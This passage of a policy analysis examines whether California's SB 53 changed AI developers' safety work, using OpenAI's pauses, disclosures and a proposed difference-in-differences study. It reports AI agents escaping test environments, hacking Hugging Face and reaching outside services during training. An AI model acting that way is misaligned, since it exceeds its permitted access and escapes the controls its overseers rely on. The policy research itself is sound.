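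A mandatory report might not have added much. Arnold and Llerena point out that existing laws require reports to include little more than the date and a short summary. They wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. LaRoche (2026) adds in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

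California learned more by investigating OpenAI than from the company's public reports. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

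The incident is a fairly good test of SB 53's reporting duty but a poor test of the rest of the law. It doesn't prove that SB 53 failed to raise safety spending, since OpenAI could have spent more because of the law and still had the accident. But SB 53 sets no standard for test environments, so unless OpenAI's own framework promised better isolation, the law gave the company no direct reason to pay for it.

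### OpenAI's pauses

A pause is the form of safety investment that outsiders can most easily see. OpenAI disclosed three stops in 2026.

The first became public on July 20, a day before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. The company had paused a pre-release model after it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED describes this as a separate incident.

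On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The Hugging Face disclosure four weeks earlier was probably the main reason for the pause.

The third stop was the broadest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that it lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. A research model that had gained limited internet access triggered the stop. California's complaint, which apparently describes the same incident in less flattering terms, says that an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI has since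 built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

No compute threshold appears to have contributed to any of these stops. Neither SB 53 nor the other laws in force require a developer to stop at 10^26 operations or at any other number. A model's behavior set off the first and third stops, and very likely the second.

The cost of the stops also makes it unlikely that SB 53's penalties caused them. A month's delay costs $100 million in the running example, so an eleven-day pause would cost about $37 million if each day of it delayed a release by a day. A developer that cared only about avoiding SB 53's $1 million penalty would have kept training.

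Broader legal pressure is harder to rule out. California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, and Newsom ordered his review on September 18, two days before the last pause began. A company expecting a lawsuit would lose more from a second accident, which means a higher *φ* in the running example. This could explain why OpenAI stopped for eleven days instead of two. But the investigation grew out of the Hugging Face attack and was unrelated to how much compute anyone used.

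### Weaker promises to pause

OpenAI was stopping more often, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. KQED reported the finding in July 2026, about half a year after SB 53 took effect.

SB 53 may have led developers to narrow their safety promises, because it turns a published framework into a legal obligation, and breaking a promise can now bring a penalty. Suppose a developer would pause in only half of the situations that its old promise covered. Before the law, it could keep the broad promise for the sake of its reputation, but now it has a reason to limit the promise to the situations in which it would pause.

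Competition explains the change at least as well as the law does. A company that expects its rivals to keep going has good reason to drop a promise to stop, whatever the law says. All four companies in the finding fall under the same state law, so it offers no comparison with companies outside it. Comparing the dates of each version of the companies' frameworks with the dates the bill advanced would help check the timing. If most of the cuts came before mid-2025, SB 53 probably didn't cause them.

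The pauses also show that a developer's promises may be a poor guide to its conduct. OpenAI stopped three times in 2026, but a study that scored only the published frameworks would record it as less willing to stop that year.

### Signs that the law mattered

OpenAI has written a governance framework to match the state laws. This is evidence that the laws influenced the document, but weaker evidence that they changed what OpenAI does. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework with ten categories of content, so their frameworks will probably cover all ten. The major developers already had voluntary frameworks when the bill passed, and the new text may describe the same tests under different headings.

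The most informative parts of a new framework are commitments that cost money, match a duty in the law and were missing from the previous version. Suppose a company began assessing the risks of its internal-only models in January 2026, when the quarterly summaries became mandatory. The law would be the obvious explanation. If the company had done the same assessments since 2024 and now also sends the state a summary, the law has added only the work of writing that summary.

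*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The company may have found that complying with the law cost it little. Or, having decided to spend more on safety after July, it may have wanted its rivals to bear the same cost. In the running example, a developer that loses a dollar of market position for every dollar of safety work spends $18 million, and one that loses nothing to rivals spends $32 million. A rule that binds everyone can move a developer's spending from $18 million towards $32 million, so even a purely selfish company might ask for one. Neither explanation implies that the existing law had raised spending.

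The case that the law had a large effect on what developers do is weak. The law led to the visible changes in their documents, but the expensive changes in their conduct came after accidents. The law could easily have a small effect on spending that isn't publicly visible.

### Designing a study

A before-and-after comparison would credit the law with everything else that changed in 2026. The usual remedy is to subtract the change among companies that the law doesn't cover:

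$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

A difference-in-differences estimate takes the change in the average for covered companies and subtracts the change in the average for the others. Suppose covered companies went from an average of 40 days of testing per model to 70, while the others went from 30 to 50. The estimated effect of the law is 30 − 20, or 10 extra days per model.

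The best comparison group for companies that have trained models above 10^26 FLOP would be companies that have trained models above 10^25 but none above 10^26. The EU's heavier duties apply to both groups if they sell in Europe, so subtracting the change in the comparison group from the change in the other group should remove most of the effect of EU law and leave that of the American threshold. The researcher should compare whole companies before individual models, because very few models had crossed 10^26 before SB 53, which leaves little earlier data on models above the threshold.

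Comparing a company's models just above 10^26 operations with those just below is still worthwhile as a second test. A difference in safety work would be good evidence that the threshold itself matters. Finding no difference would be ambiguous, because the law might have led a company with one safety team to improve its work on every model.

The dates need as much care as the companies.

| Period | How to use it |
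|---|---|
| January 2024 to September 28, 2025 | Baseline, before Newsom signed SB 53 |
| September 29 to December 31, 2025 | Leave out, since developers knew that the law was coming |
| January 1 to July 15, 2026 | Main test of SB 53 |
| July 16, 2026 to December 31, 2027 | Analyze separately, because the Hugging Face attack changed behavior too |
| From January 1, 2028 | Test of the Illinois audits |

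That leaves only six and a half months for the main test. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 but will add little to that test, because it imposes similar duties on much the same companies. The Illinois audits are more promising, because independent checking will be new for all of these companies.

For each model, a researcher would want the planned and actual training compute and release dates, the dates when training and testing ended, spending on each kind of safety work, and a list of the changes the developer made because of tests. Public reports supply only a small part of this. A state agency could ask developers for the rest and promise to keep it confidential, or the legislature could require developers to provide it.

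### How many models it would take

The number of models needed depends on how large an effect the researcher hopes to find. Let *σ* be the spread in safety spending between similar models, measured in logarithms, and *δ* the logarithm of the ratio by which the law raises spending. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% level of significance, each of the four groups in the formula (covered and uncovered, before and after) needs roughly

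$$n \approx \frac{32\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If *σ* is 0.5, about two thirds of similar models are within a factor of 1.65 of the typical amount. The table applies this value to three duties in the running example.

| What the law does | Safety spending | Models needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure raises the developer's share of the harm by 20% | $32 million to $36 million | About 700 |
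| A $1 million penalty enforces a promise to spend more | $32 million to $39 million | About 220 |
| A minimum at the efficient level | $32 million to $78 million | About 10 |

SB 53 belongs in the first two rows, and it applies to only a handful of companies, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* points out. No statistical study will find an effect that small among so few developers. Ten models per group is within reach, so officials could hope to measure the effect of a strict minimum like the one California is now considering. (Models from the same company tend to resemble one another, which raises all three numbers somewhat.)

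When a law requires little of developers, a few companies' internal records would probably reveal more about its effect than any regression. For each release since January 2026, an investigator could check whether the company changed its budget, tests or schedule after its lawyers reviewed the law, and ask staff whether they had already planned the change. This method can't measure the law's effect precisely, but it can distinguish a company that hired twenty testers because of SB 53 from one that renamed a document. Dated emails and budgets are better evidence than interviews, because companies have reason to exaggerate the law's influence when they want to look obedient and to play it down when they want to look responsible.

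### What would mislead it

Public incident counts can easily mislead because they depend on how much companies disclose. According to the state, OpenAI had made only about a third of its incidents public. If a stricter law cut the true number from 80 to 60 but raised the share made public from one third to two thirds, the public count would rise from about 27 to 40, and the law would appear to have made things worse. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but their rivals may have had failures they didn't disclose.

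Errors in measuring training compute would make a real effect look smaller. If one in five models on each side of the 10^26 threshold belongs on the other side, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of the true one. Developers that trim their models to stay below the threshold would add a further bias, because they would count as uncovered even though the law had changed their behavior. Asking developers for both planned and actual compute would reveal these cases.

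The choice of units can change the answer too. In the example with 40 and 70 days of testing, the covered companies increased testing by 75% and the others by 67%. The estimated effect is 10 days, a third of the covered companies' increase, if the researcher compares days, but about 5% if the researcher compares ratios. Neither method is wrong, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the data.

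Companies may also change their testing because officials are measuring it. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company gains by doing fewer or weaker risk assessments if its duty to report begins only when it assesses a risk and the law sets no minimum for assessments. Researchers who counted reported risks would then mistake less testing for more safety.

The California Department of Technology could use its yearly review of SB 53 to ask developers for their budgets and testing dates, because the review should draw on outside input as well as technological developments, according to the Governor of California (2025). The department should ask soon, because a baseline collected after new rules take effect would depend on companies' selective recall of what they did before.
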